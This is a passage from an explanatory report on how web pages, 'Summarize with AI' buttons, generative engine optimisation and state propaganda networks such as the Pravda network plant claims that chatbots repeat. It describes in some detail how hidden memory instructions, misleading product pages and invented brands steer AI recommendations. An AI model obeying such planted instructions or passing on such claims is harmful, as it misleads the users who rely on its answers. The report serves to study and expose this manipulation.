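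ICML's approach is easier to defend than Link's. Its reviewers had agreed to the rule, many of them could have found out about the test before writing their reviews, and a person checked the evidence before ICML rejected anyone's paper. A developer using jqwik 1.10.0 could have lost work without having agreed to anything and without any person making the decision.

A software maintainer could use a similar test by adding a request to the project's contributor guide that AI agents include a certain word in any code they propose. Finding the word would be a reason to question the contributor, but weak grounds for a ban. Humans read the guide too, so a careful contributor might include the word by mistake, and a dishonest one could easily remove it from AI-written code.

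## Promotional text aimed at AI recommendations

Planted text can promote something without instructing the AI that reads it. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, claiming he had eaten seven and a half at a South Dakota championship that never took place. The others on the list were invented people and real reporters who had agreed to appear.

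Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking as fact. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, though Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* says Claude may just have been slower to pick up the article.

### A claim with no competition

Germain's page gave a name to anyone asking which journalist eats the most hot dogs, so he did not need to hide anything or address the chatbots. Because the page planted a claim rather than an instruction, a model that ignores planted instructions could still have repeated the claim, and searches of web crawls for such instructions would have missed it.

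The test was also very easy. According to Google's data, there were almost no searches for the subject, and nobody else had written about the contest because Germain had made it up. He had created a data void and filled it with one page. The result shows that a single planted claim can get into AI answers, but not how often one would succeed on a subject with thousands of competing pages.

Germain repeated the trick with an article about fictional traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, his interviewer searches for them during the conversation and gets a Google summary praising them. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take his hot dog title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks his claim had more support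 by then because his BBC article and several blogs had repeated it, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. Nobody has tested that explanation, but debunking also helped to spread the Sutherland Springs rumour.

The answers later changed. Gizmodo asked Google the same question and got a summary stating that no prominent technology journalist was known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT, when pressed, described the story as misinformation. By then, plenty of news coverage had explained the hoax, so the change doesn't show that either company had fixed the underlying weakness.

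Germain also found examples with more at stake. AI answers repeated a cannabis company's false claim that its sweets had no side effects, and answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and gold retirement accounts drew on press releases from the companies they recommended. These examples are more worrying than the hot dogs because many companies compete for such customers, so there is probably already other material online about these subjects. However, a few examples can't show how often this happens. Germain told Scientific American about a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product in a category, and in about 44% of cases it cited a list in which a company ranked itself first. He did not name the study. Figures like this often come from marketing firms, which have an interest in persuading companies that chatbots are easy to influence. A chatbot can also cite a company's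 list without recommending the company.

### Links that ask an assistant to remember

Also in February 2026, Microsoft reported on a more direct method, which uses the "Summarize with AI" buttons on some company websites. These buttons open the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft collected, the request was for a summary, but it also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Several assistants now keep notes about their users between conversations, so one click could influence a recommendation weeks later.

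Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found more than 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. (Elsewhere in its report, Microsoft gives the number as 50.) All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive requests were attempts to put a whole sales pitch into the assistant's memory. Site owners could add such buttons with free tools, which were marketed as a way to get more citations from AI systems.

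Germain's article had no effect until a search system found it. A summary button doesn't depend on search results, but someone has to click it. Its text then reaches the assistant as part of the user's own message, which has authority, so OpenAI's rule that web pages have none is little help. The user agreed to a summary but probably doesn't know that the request also includes a note for the assistant to keep.

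Microsoft observed attempts, but it does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether any later recommendation changed as a result. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on a biased assistant's advice is hypothetical. Microsoft acknowledges that the method's success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. The count of 50 covers only links that appeared in email, and a company can put the same button on every page of its site, so the count does not show how common the practice is.

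Many of the websites also had comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust what users post there. A company's self-promotion could therefore also promote its commenters' posts.

### Rewriting a page without changing the facts

Marketers call writing web pages for AI answers generative engine optimisation (GEO), after the older search engine optimisation (SEO). *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) credits Aggarwal and colleagues with introducing the idea and showing that adding statistics and citations to a page makes it more visible in AI answers. Researchers have since reached very different conclusions about how well GEO works, mainly because they tested different kinds of rewriting against different competition.

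In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) found that rewriting a product page without changing its facts had almost no effect on how AI models ranked it. They gave four models a shopping question and five real product pages, and asked for a ranking. They then rewrote one page in three ways, including putting the most important information first and adopting a more authoritative tone. Across 24 questions, rewriting moved the page up by an average of 0.02 places out of five, which could easily be chance. Brand and product names mattered far more, with the page ranking 0.44 places higher under its real names than under invented ones.

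In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) measured larger effects in both directions. They took 2,000 shopping requests, each with ten Amazon listings, and had a language model rewrite one listing so that other models would rank it higher. With a simple one-sentence instruction, the average change ranged from a drop of half a place to a rise of 1.1 places, depending on which models did the rewriting and the ranking. Advertising language lowered a product by between 1.2 and 2.3 places, and turning the description into a short story lowered it by more than four.

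The researchers then used software to improve the rewriting instructions by trial and error. Fifteen very different starting points led to similar advice: keep the facts, use words that a likely buyer would use, and make the description easy to scan. In a separate test, the researchers told the ranking models to mark down manipulative descriptions, and crudely manipulative ones usually fell in the rankings. Bagga and colleagues conclude that under these conditions GEO rewards real improvements to a page. Their results support this conclusion for obvious manipulation, but models can't mark down manipulation they don't recognise.

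In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains from rewriting on live web pages. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of one product for each, with identical specifications. One version had a plain description, and the other five had descriptions written with different GEO methods. They asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to open all six pages and rank them. The version written with a method called CORE ranked first for 76% of the brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini. If the wording made no difference, each version would rank first about 17% of the time.

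These figures probably overstate what an ordinary seller could achieve. Kong and colleagues gave the chatbots the pages' addresses, so the test doesn't show that a search system would have found them. They had also used ChatGPT's rankings to revise the CORE descriptions that weren't winning, so the 76% reflects what a persistent seller could do. Gemini's result depended heavily on page order. When all the prices were equal, CORE came first 82.5% of the time with the pages in random order, but less than 30% of the time in either of two fixed orders. Claude, which received the text directly instead of opening the pages, favored the plain descriptions and ranked CORE's last on average.

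The competition in Kong and colleagues' study was also unusual, because the six products differed only in wording and, in the main test, very slightly in price. The wording therefore had to decide the ranking. Monaco and colleagues used five different products from real companies, which gave a model better reasons than wording to prefer one. This probably explains much of the gap between the two studies' results.

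### Misleading pages and invented products

Misleading text has a much larger effect than honest rewriting. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 600 cases, each with a buyer's requirements, a shortlist of products and a set of documents about them. They chose a product that was a poor match for the buyer and rewrote one page under the seller's control to promote it, leaving the other documents unchanged. The table shows how often that product reached the model's top three, averaged over eight realistic kinds of misleading page.

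| Model | Truthful rewrite | Misleading rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% |

The truthful rewrite is the important comparison because it had the same layout as the misleading ones. With the three smaller models, it did little or no better than the original page. The test did not include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the rates may not apply to them.

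Planted instructions accounted for little of the effect. Telling the three smaller models to disregard any commands in the documents changed the result by no more than three percentage points. A page also did not need to contain a false statement. One kind of page left out the limitation that made the product unsuitable, presented the rest as questions and answers, and got the product into the top three in 81% to 89% of trials. Having the models check important claims against all the documents before ranking helped more, but flawed products still reached the top three in 39% to 73% of trials.

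Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, saved real Chinese search results for 225 products, ten pages for each, and replaced the leading brand in some pages with an invented one. They then asked 12 models for recommendations. With the top three pages altered, the models recommended the fake brand in 43% of cases on average, ranging from 13% to 74% depending on the model. They never recommended it in 275 trials with the original pages.

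When a single altered page was the first result, it fooled six open models in 2% to 27% of cases. Lower on the list, it fooled them in 1% to 4%. With three altered pages, the average rate was 82% for restaurants and 23% for phones and computers. Luo and Chen attribute this difference to how much the models had learned about the real brands in each category. The pattern resembles a data void, except that information is missing from what the model has learned as well as from what it finds on the web.

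The altered pages kept the web addresses and search positions of the genuine ones, which a fraudster would have to earn. That may be easier than it sounds, because in more than half of the searches the first result was on a forum, blog platform or similar site where anyone with an account could write. In March 2026 Chinese state television's annual consumer-rights programme exposed companies that planted fake reviews for money. According to Luo and Chen, the companies could get an invented brand into the top recommendations of popular Chinese assistants within hours.

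### What GEO inherits from search spam

Fake reviews, pages built around the exact words people search for, and rankings in which publishers put themselves first are older than chatbots. Search engines have had years to develop defences against these tricks, and AI search systems still benefit from those defences. Li and colleagues cite measurements of working AI search systems in which the search stage removed traditional spam, but text written to influence the model that reads the results still got through.

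People who ask an AI are also less likely to notice that the winner of a ranking published it. An ordinary search would have led them to Germain's own website, where this was plain, but he points out that people seldom follow the links in an AI answer. Microsoft compares the summary buttons with adware as well as search spam, because the saved note stays with the user and keeps promoting the company without their informed consent. The adware comparison fits the buttons well, but not a rewritten web page.

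The boundary between ordinary optimisation and manipulation is unclear. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a shop that advertises "the best and cheapest smartphones" because customers are likely to ask for that. Traditional SEO encourages shops to match their customers' words, but closely matching text influences language models' output even when it is false. A filter could not tell whether the shop's claim was false without information about the price and quality of smartphones.

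Li and colleagues argue that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent, not in method. This is reasonable as a moral distinction but of little use to a filter, which can't detect why someone wrote a page. The signs it can detect, such as statistics, citations and a confident tone, are also common on good pages. Li and colleagues developed a defence that reduced the success rate of GEO attacks from 50% to 6% in their tests, while preserving 94% of models' use of honest evidence. That is a good result, though some honest publishers would still lose visibility.

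A more practical test is whether the text is true, whether it discloses who wrote it, and whether the user would have agreed to it. A company that describes its own product clearly and accurately passes, even if it wrote the description with chatbots in mind. Fake customer reviews fail, and so does a summary button with an undisclosed request for the AI to remember the company. Leaving out a product's limitations is harder to judge. Advertisers do this routinely, and readers make allowances because they know they are looking at an advertisement, but someone reading an AI recommendation may not know that it draws on one.

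### The publishers' case

Publishers can fairly reply that AI recommendations are not neutral to begin with. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products that differed only in name. One name belonged to a well-known brand and the other nine were invented. The models chose the well-known brand in all 670 valid trials. A new company with an equally good product would therefore not be recommended unless it gave the model a reason to choose it.

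In head-to-head comparisons, the unknown brand needed an advantage of less than a tenth of a star in customer ratings to win half the time. So a small company that makes its real strengths easy for a model to find may be correcting a bias toward known brands, and its customers may also benefit.

Companies also have to consider what their competitors are doing. Chu and Hou gave some of the invented brands authoritative marketing copy and left the well-known brand's description neutral. They measured how often the models still recommended the well-known brand:

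| Invented brands using the copy | Recommendations for the well-known brand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 19.8% |
| 3 | 55.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% |
| 9 | 93.8% |

The first brand to optimise its copy for AI recommendations gained a great deal. When all nine brands did it, the copy no longer distinguished them, and the models mostly went back to recommending the familiar brand. But invented brands that didn't optimise while others did received no recommendations. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by optimising regardless of what the others do, although together they gain almost nothing. A publisher that dislikes the practice may still feel unable to avoid it.

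Paid advertising does not remove the incentive to plant promotional text. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for some American users, and it says the advertisements don't affect the answers. Chu and Hou argue that a place in the answer itself can be worth more than an advertisement below it.

The experiment is a weaker defence of what the brands actually did. Chu and Hou describe the copy as legitimate marketing, but it included invented clinical evidence. In an earlier test, such claims let an unknown brand beat the well-known one 73% of the time, compared with about 4% without them. Warnings about limited stock and similar sales pressure worked only about one time in ten. Claude chose the unknown brand in 55% of trials when the claims were moderate and 9% when they were aggressive. These results explain why a seller might be tempted to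 invent a clinical trial. They also show how this would harm honest competitors, and those with real trials to report have the most to gain from a rule against invented ones.

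## The Pravda network and its disputed effect on chatbots

Governments and their supporters can plant claims on a much larger scale than a company promoting its products. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported that leading chatbots repeated false stories from the network in a third of their answers. That October, academics put the figure at 5% and found little sign that the network had manipulated the chatbots.

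### What the network publishes

VIGINUM, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The European Union imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025. The sites consist entirely of material copied in bulk from Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging service Telegram. Each site's name refers to a country or a theme, such as NATO or Trump.

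The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, reported in *Link by link* (2025) that the network had published more than 5.8 million articles on 87 sites. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) put the total at just over 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages.

Part of that increase comes from better counting, because CheckFirst, a Finnish company, had rebuilt its archive and recovered articles it had missed. CheckFirst dates 6.8 million articles to 2025 and 5.2 million to 2026, up to 28 October. That leaves about 3 million for earlier years, so the network had already published nearly 10 million by the end of 2025, and ISD's figure was probably too low. The pace has been fairly steady, at roughly 18,600 articles a day in 2025 and 17,300 in 2026. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, used a short sample to estimate that the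 network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. That figure is often cited, but CheckFirst's archive suggests that it was too high, though the two organisations may not have covered the same sites.

Few people visit these sites directly. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites estimates of 955 visitors a month for one of the English-language sites and 1,006 for the NATO site, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

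Some people do find the articles. ISD identified 919 outside sites that had linked to the network in the year to July 2025, and reviewed one page from each of the 303 that published in English. It found that 81% of those pages treated the Pravda article as a credible source, including pages from The Atlantic and Politico. Search engines count a link as a sign of trust even when the page refutes the article, so these links may help the network reach chatbots that search the web. Wikipedia articles have also linked to the network.

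### What the network is for

The network's output is well documented, but its purpose is inferred. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project argued that a network with so many articles and so few readers was probably meant for AI systems. It used the term "LLM grooming" for publishing large amounts of text in the hope that language models will absorb or cite it. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) considers this aim almost certain.

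NewsGuard supports the inference with a January 2025 speech in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda there. He said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for his own fake news sites, and NewsGuard does not show that he runs the Pravda network or speaks for it. He also exaggerates, as in a boast quoted by UTS (2025), a post from the University of Technology Sydney, that his sites had "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence". That percentage has no clear meaning.

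The network could have other purposes. *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* notes that some researchers think it exists to signal Russia's influence to Western observers. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how it also carries material from RT and Sputnik, another state outlet, whose sites are under EU sanctions. According to DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, the operators released a batch of new sites in April 2024, before the European Parliament elections, which suggests that they also had voters in mind. The network could serve all these purposes at once, because copying an article to one more site costs almost nothing.

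Leaked files give more direct evidence of intent for a different Russian operation. Bloomberg News reviewed 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a private Russian company, according to beSpacific's *Russia’s Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality*. One file described about 200,000 web pages for a project aimed at Germany and a plan to "train" six AI platforms with edited articles. An outsider can't train ChatGPT, so this presumably meant publishing pages for it to find. RBC-Ukraine notes that most of the documents don't carry the agency's logo. Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, assumes that the leak is genuine, according to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*. If he is right, some Russian propagandists do plan to influence AI systems, but the files are not about the Pravda network, and they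 record plans rather than results.

### Two audits with different answers

NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that the network had spread and asked ten chatbots about each in three ways. It posed as an innocent user who wanted the facts, as someone who assumed the story was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes adding instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false story, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

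For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions. Five came from NewsGuard's report. Three were about broad claims that the mainstream press had often debunked, such as that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers asked every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern to allow for random variation.

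| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok |
| Prompts | 15 stories, three styles each | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.55% | 5% (21 answers) |
| Linked to the network | 12% (56 answers) | 8% (34 answers) |

The two audits differ almost sevenfold on how often chatbots repeated false stories, but much less on how often they linked to the network's pages. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how the chatbots handled false stories rather than how often they encountered the network's pages.

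Wording probably accounts for some of the gap. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts pushed the chatbot towards the false story. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the ban, although there had been no ban. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and told the chatbot to begin with yes or no. NewsGuard's report gives only a combined figure for its three styles of prompt, so it doesn't show how much the wording mattered. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit for ISD, gives a rough idea. It found that chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for slanted ones and 24% for malicious ones. If the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims varied in the same proportions, NewsGuard's neutral questions would still have produced a false answer about a fifth of the time.

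The two audits also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the story with only "a caveat urging caution", while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of mixing up false claims that a chatbot repeats with ones it flags as disinformation. This is only partly fair, because NewsGuard's published rules count an answer that calls the story misinformation as a debunk. But an answer that reports a story and adds that nobody has confirmed it could fail NewsGuard's audit and pass the other.

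NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues left out. It did not publish separate results for each chatbot, so outsiders cannot compare results for the four chatbots probably included in both audits. If the other six did badly, the choice of chatbots could explain much of the difference between the two audits' results.

Alyukov and colleagues also ran their test later, nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, which explained why the stories behind five of the test's questions were false. A chatbot that searched the web in late April could find that explanation, or press coverage of it, while in February it might have found little besides the false story. Neither audit can show whether this changed the answers, though coverage of Thomas Germain's hot dog hoax seems to have changed chatbots' answers in that case.

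Language explains little of the difference between the findings, since Alyukov and colleagues asked everything in English and the prompts NewsGuard published are also in English. The role of web search is harder to judge. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, as an ordinary user would, and NewsGuard doesn't mention the search setting in its description of its method. Searching can lead a chatbot to Pravda articles, but also to articles that refute them.

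Neither headline figure measures the network's own effect. The network copies its stories from elsewhere, so a chatbot that repeats one may have found it on RT or social media. Only 56 of NewsGuard's 450 answers linked to the network, and some of those debunked the claim. Two of the ten chatbots don't show their sources, so that count could have missed answers that drew on the network. In the other audit, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never linked to the network. Only four answers in that audit cited the network in support of a false claim.

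However, the 5% figure should not be too reassuring. Of the 30 answers that linked to the network without supporting the claim, only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. Ten presented the claim as the subject of conflicting reports, which makes an invented story seem more credible than it is.

### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues used their results to test two explanations for the Pravda links. They reasoned that the links should appear in answers to all kinds of questions if grooming had worked, but mainly in answers to obscure questions if the cause was data voids. They found no links in 96 answers to the broad questions, 14 in 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in 160 answers to the questions based on obscure stories.

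This fits the data void explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the total of 416 answers suggests, because the researchers asked the same few questions repeatedly. All 34 links came from Copilot's answers to four questions and Grok's answers to one. For three of its four questions, Copilot linked to the network every time. The researchers had also written the obscure questions to match Pravda stories, so it is not surprising that searches found those stories.

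The two explanations are also compatible. A data void explains why a planted page gets into an answer, while grooming is a theory about why somebody published the page. Filling data voids would help a propagandist reach chatbots, and Lawfare describes false stories spreading through fringe sites until AI systems pick them up for lack of anything better. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network with this aim would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. But a network that publishes 18,000 articles a day will fill some data voids by accident, so it doesn't need to choose its subjects.

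The results are evidence against the stronger claim that volume alone can outweigh good reporting. The network has published a great deal about NATO and Ukraine, yet none of the answers to broad questions on those subjects linked to it. Maristany de las Casas put 15 questions about the war to four chatbots in five languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in almost 18% of the 300 answers, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Chatbots that search for news of the war seem to find RT and related outlets more readily than the Pravda network, which copies them.

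Researchers could separate the explanations better with a few further tests:

- They could ask each question with web search on and off. A false story that appears only with search on must have come from a page the chatbot retrieved. One that persists with search off may come from training, though a model can also make up an answer that happens to match. DFRLab has found Pravda pages in an archive that AI developers use for training, but not proof that a model learned from them.
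- They could remove the network's pages from the search results and ask again. If the chatbot then repeated the same story from the original Russian source, the network would have added little.
- They could compare stories that have similar amounts of reliable coverage but different numbers of copies. If more copies led to more false answers, volume would matter in its own right.
- They could follow a new story from the day it appears and ask about it before and after the first fact-check. A sharp improvement would point to a data void.

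NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a finding by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. If both conditions matter, publishing many copies can make a data void worse, and neither side of the dispute is entirely right.

None of these tests would reveal what the network's operators intended. That would take internal documents like the ones leaked from the Social Design Agency.

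### Audits of newer chatbots

In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025, and asked a neutral and a leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. All six corrected the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russian forces had shelled.

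Debunks made up 48% of answers in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, so chatbots have probably improved since then. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the new test included no malicious prompts, used different stories and left out four of the earlier chatbots. The remaining quarter of answers in the new test includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. Meta AI, for example, attributed an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

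NPR also put the questions to search engines, which the 2025 audits had not done. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the false story. By that measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than either, mainly because Microsoft's Bing summaries did not debunk the stories most of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare, which is a fair point about how often users encounter these stories but doesn't address the failures when users ask about them.

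State-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed than where it succeeded. The sources may have misled it, but a data void would produce the same pattern. When no reliable outlet has covered a story, a chatbot has worse sources to draw on and the question is harder to answer.

*GEO for Geopolitics*, a 2026 report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the think tank Demos, found a lower success rate for a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the EU has sanctioned. The late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded the organization, which publishes invented investigations. Miller's *AI Manipulation* (2026) reports that 16.6% of 3,000 answers from five models served the operation's purpose, and another 30.9% used its claims without warning the reader about the source. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that 52% refuted the claims. In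 one answer, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in mining cryptocurrency at state power stations.

flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots go along with made-up stories about one time in six when asked leading questions about them. But it disputes that the report shows Russia designed the websites for AI systems. Miller's evidence includes that 98% of the pages examined set no limit on how much text AI crawlers could extract. This is weak evidence of intent, because many ordinary websites set no limit either. CheckFirst's own page about the Pravda network, for instance, lets search engines show extracts of any length.

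Other 2026 studies counted citations. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found that 57% of answers about international conflicts cited state-aligned sources, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). The newsletter Anchor Change reports that Forum AI found citations to state-controlled foreign media in about 15% of all answers and 35% of those on foreign policy. These figures measure how often chatbots cite such sources, not how often they repeat falsehoods. In one of Forum AI's examples, Claude cited the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, a strange source, when asked what form of government the United States has, but the answer may still have been correct.

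None of these audits isolates the Pravda network's contribution, so the best estimates of how often chatbots link to it still date from 2025. They also leave smaller languages largely untested. NPR asked its questions in English, and Maristany de las Casas added only Spanish, French, German and Italian, with similar results. The network publishes in 47 languages, and if the data void explanation is right, chatbots should fail more often in languages with few news organisations and fact-checkers. The closest evidence comes from Sadeghi, Maitland and Lee (2025) of NewsGuard, who traced 18 false claims about Armenia's government through eight languages and found that chatbots repeated some of them, but gave no rate.

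### Chinese operations

The Pravda network can be compared with Glassbridge, Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Most of Glassbridge's pages load their text only after a browser runs a program, so a simple crawler that doesn't run it saves an empty page. DFRLab attributes the operation's limited reach into AI systems to this design, which evidently didn't take AI crawlers into account.

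According to NPR, a study in Nature found that language models spoke more favourably of China's government when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. The researchers attribute this to the state's control of the media, and found a similar pattern in other countries with little press freedom. A government can therefore influence a model's answers without planting text for it, by controlling most of what people publish in the country's language.

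## Wikis and training data

The Pravda network publishes mostly on its own sites, which hardly anyone visits. A sentence on Wikipedia has a much larger audience, and it can reach AI systems by all three routes. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles without earning a reputation. The articles rank high in search results, so chatbots often find and cite them, and AI companies also train models on them.

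Wikipedia has more than 67 million articles in 300 languages (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). That is a small part of the web, but developers have given it extra weight in training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) puts Wikipedia at 3% of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Wikipedia supplied only about 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens in the available data, or 0.6%, so OpenAI seems to have used it about five times as heavily as its size would suggest.

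AI companies also pay for convenient bulk access to Wikipedia, though its articles remain free for anyone to reuse. In January 2026, the foundation that runs Wikipedia announced deals with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon and disclosed earlier ones with Perplexity and Mistral, according to *Every view on the 25th anniversary of everything* (Bri and Smallbones, 2026), a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper.

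### Pravda links on 1,672 pages

In March 2025 DFRLab and CheckFirst published a count of Wikipedia's links to the Pravda network. CheckFirst queried Wikipedia's database for articles that linked to the network's sites, then used a language model to help analyse them. It found 1,907 links on 1,672 pages, in 44 languages, leading to 162 sites. The Russian edition had 922 of the links and the Ukrainian edition 580, together almost four fifths of the total. The English edition had 133, and the French, Mandarin, German and Polish editions had fewer than 30 each. Most of the links led to a Crimean news site that DFRLab considers the first version of the network.

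About one Wikipedia article in 40,000 was affected, though many of them were about the war in Ukraine and the people involved in it. The study counted links rather than false statements, and a link to an unreliable site can support a true sentence.

DFRLab believes somebody used the links strategically. It points out that they became more common after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, that activity peaked in certain months, and that similar biographies appeared in several languages, which it takes as a sign of coordination. All of this could also have happened without a plan. Editors wrote more about the war once it had begun, they wrote in bursts when there was news, and they often translate articles with the references included.

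The Ukrainian articles are especially hard to explain as propaganda. After the invasion, articles with Pravda links increasingly documented Russian attacks and military losses, and they used the word "invasion". An editor looking for a source on a Russian officer's death may simply have found a local news item on one of these sites.

DFRLab also asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about material from the network. None warned about the network, even though some of the sources they listed described it as an influence operation. But chatbots can find the network's sites through an ordinary web search, so this test doesn't show that Wikipedia led them there. The Atlantic Council, DFRLab's parent organisation, nevertheless wrote the following month that chatbot users' exposure to pro-Kremlin content was a "direct consequence" of the network's presence on Wikipedia and news sites.

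The study does not report how Wikipedia's editors responded. They can remove links to a site once they know it is unreliable, but each language edition has its own volunteers, and someone would have to check whether another source supports each sentence that cited the site.

### Deliberate links and honest mistakes

Some of the links may well have been added deliberately. Andreyeva writes in *Taming the Machines* that VIGINUM documented the "systematic insertion" of Pravda links into Wikipedia. She says these links make the sites look more authoritative to crawlers and language models, but she doesn't say how many there were or who added them. The benefit in search rankings may be small, because Wikipedia tags its outside links to ask search engines not to treat them as endorsements.

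There is better evidence that people cite the network by mistake. Nearly a fifth of the outside pages that ISD reviewed belonged to news outlets, fact-checkers, universities or non-profits, and 34 sites with over a million visits a month had linked to a Pravda article as a reliable source. About 40% of the pages mentioned Russia or Ukraine in their headlines. ISD concludes that the network publishes so much on these subjects that writers find it when looking for sources. Volunteer editors presumably make this mistake too if professional journalists do.

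Wikipedia's public edit history would help to distinguish intentional references from careless ones, because it shows which account added a link, when, and what else that account did. European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* describes an earlier study that used this record to investigate why such outlets were cited, whether by intent or carelessness.

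Another study, which The Signpost (2022) describes, searched eight years of edits to a single article for accounts that Wikipedia later banned. It found 89, mostly banned for sockpuppeting, in which one person poses as several. This method is easy to automate because researchers can use Wikipedia's own decisions about who broke the rules. But a ban for sockpuppeting doesn't show that someone worked for Russia, and the method misses anyone who was never caught. Applying it to the 1,907 Pravda links would at least show how many came from accounts with a record of deception.

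### Covert editing for people and for AI

People edit Wikipedia covertly for pay, but there is little evidence that they do it to influence AI answers. In January 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* that Portland Communications had hired middlemen to edit articles for clients including Qatar. Six former employees described some of this work. The edits added caveats to criticism of Qatar or buried it under more favourable material. Wikipedia banned a network of 26 accounts that the Bureau linked to one contractor, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Portland said it had no relationship with that firm and strictly followed the rules of the platforms it used, as quoted in Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*.

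The contractor's edits date from 2016 to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so they must have been meant for human readers. A company that did the same today would probably also influence chatbots, whether or not it intended to.

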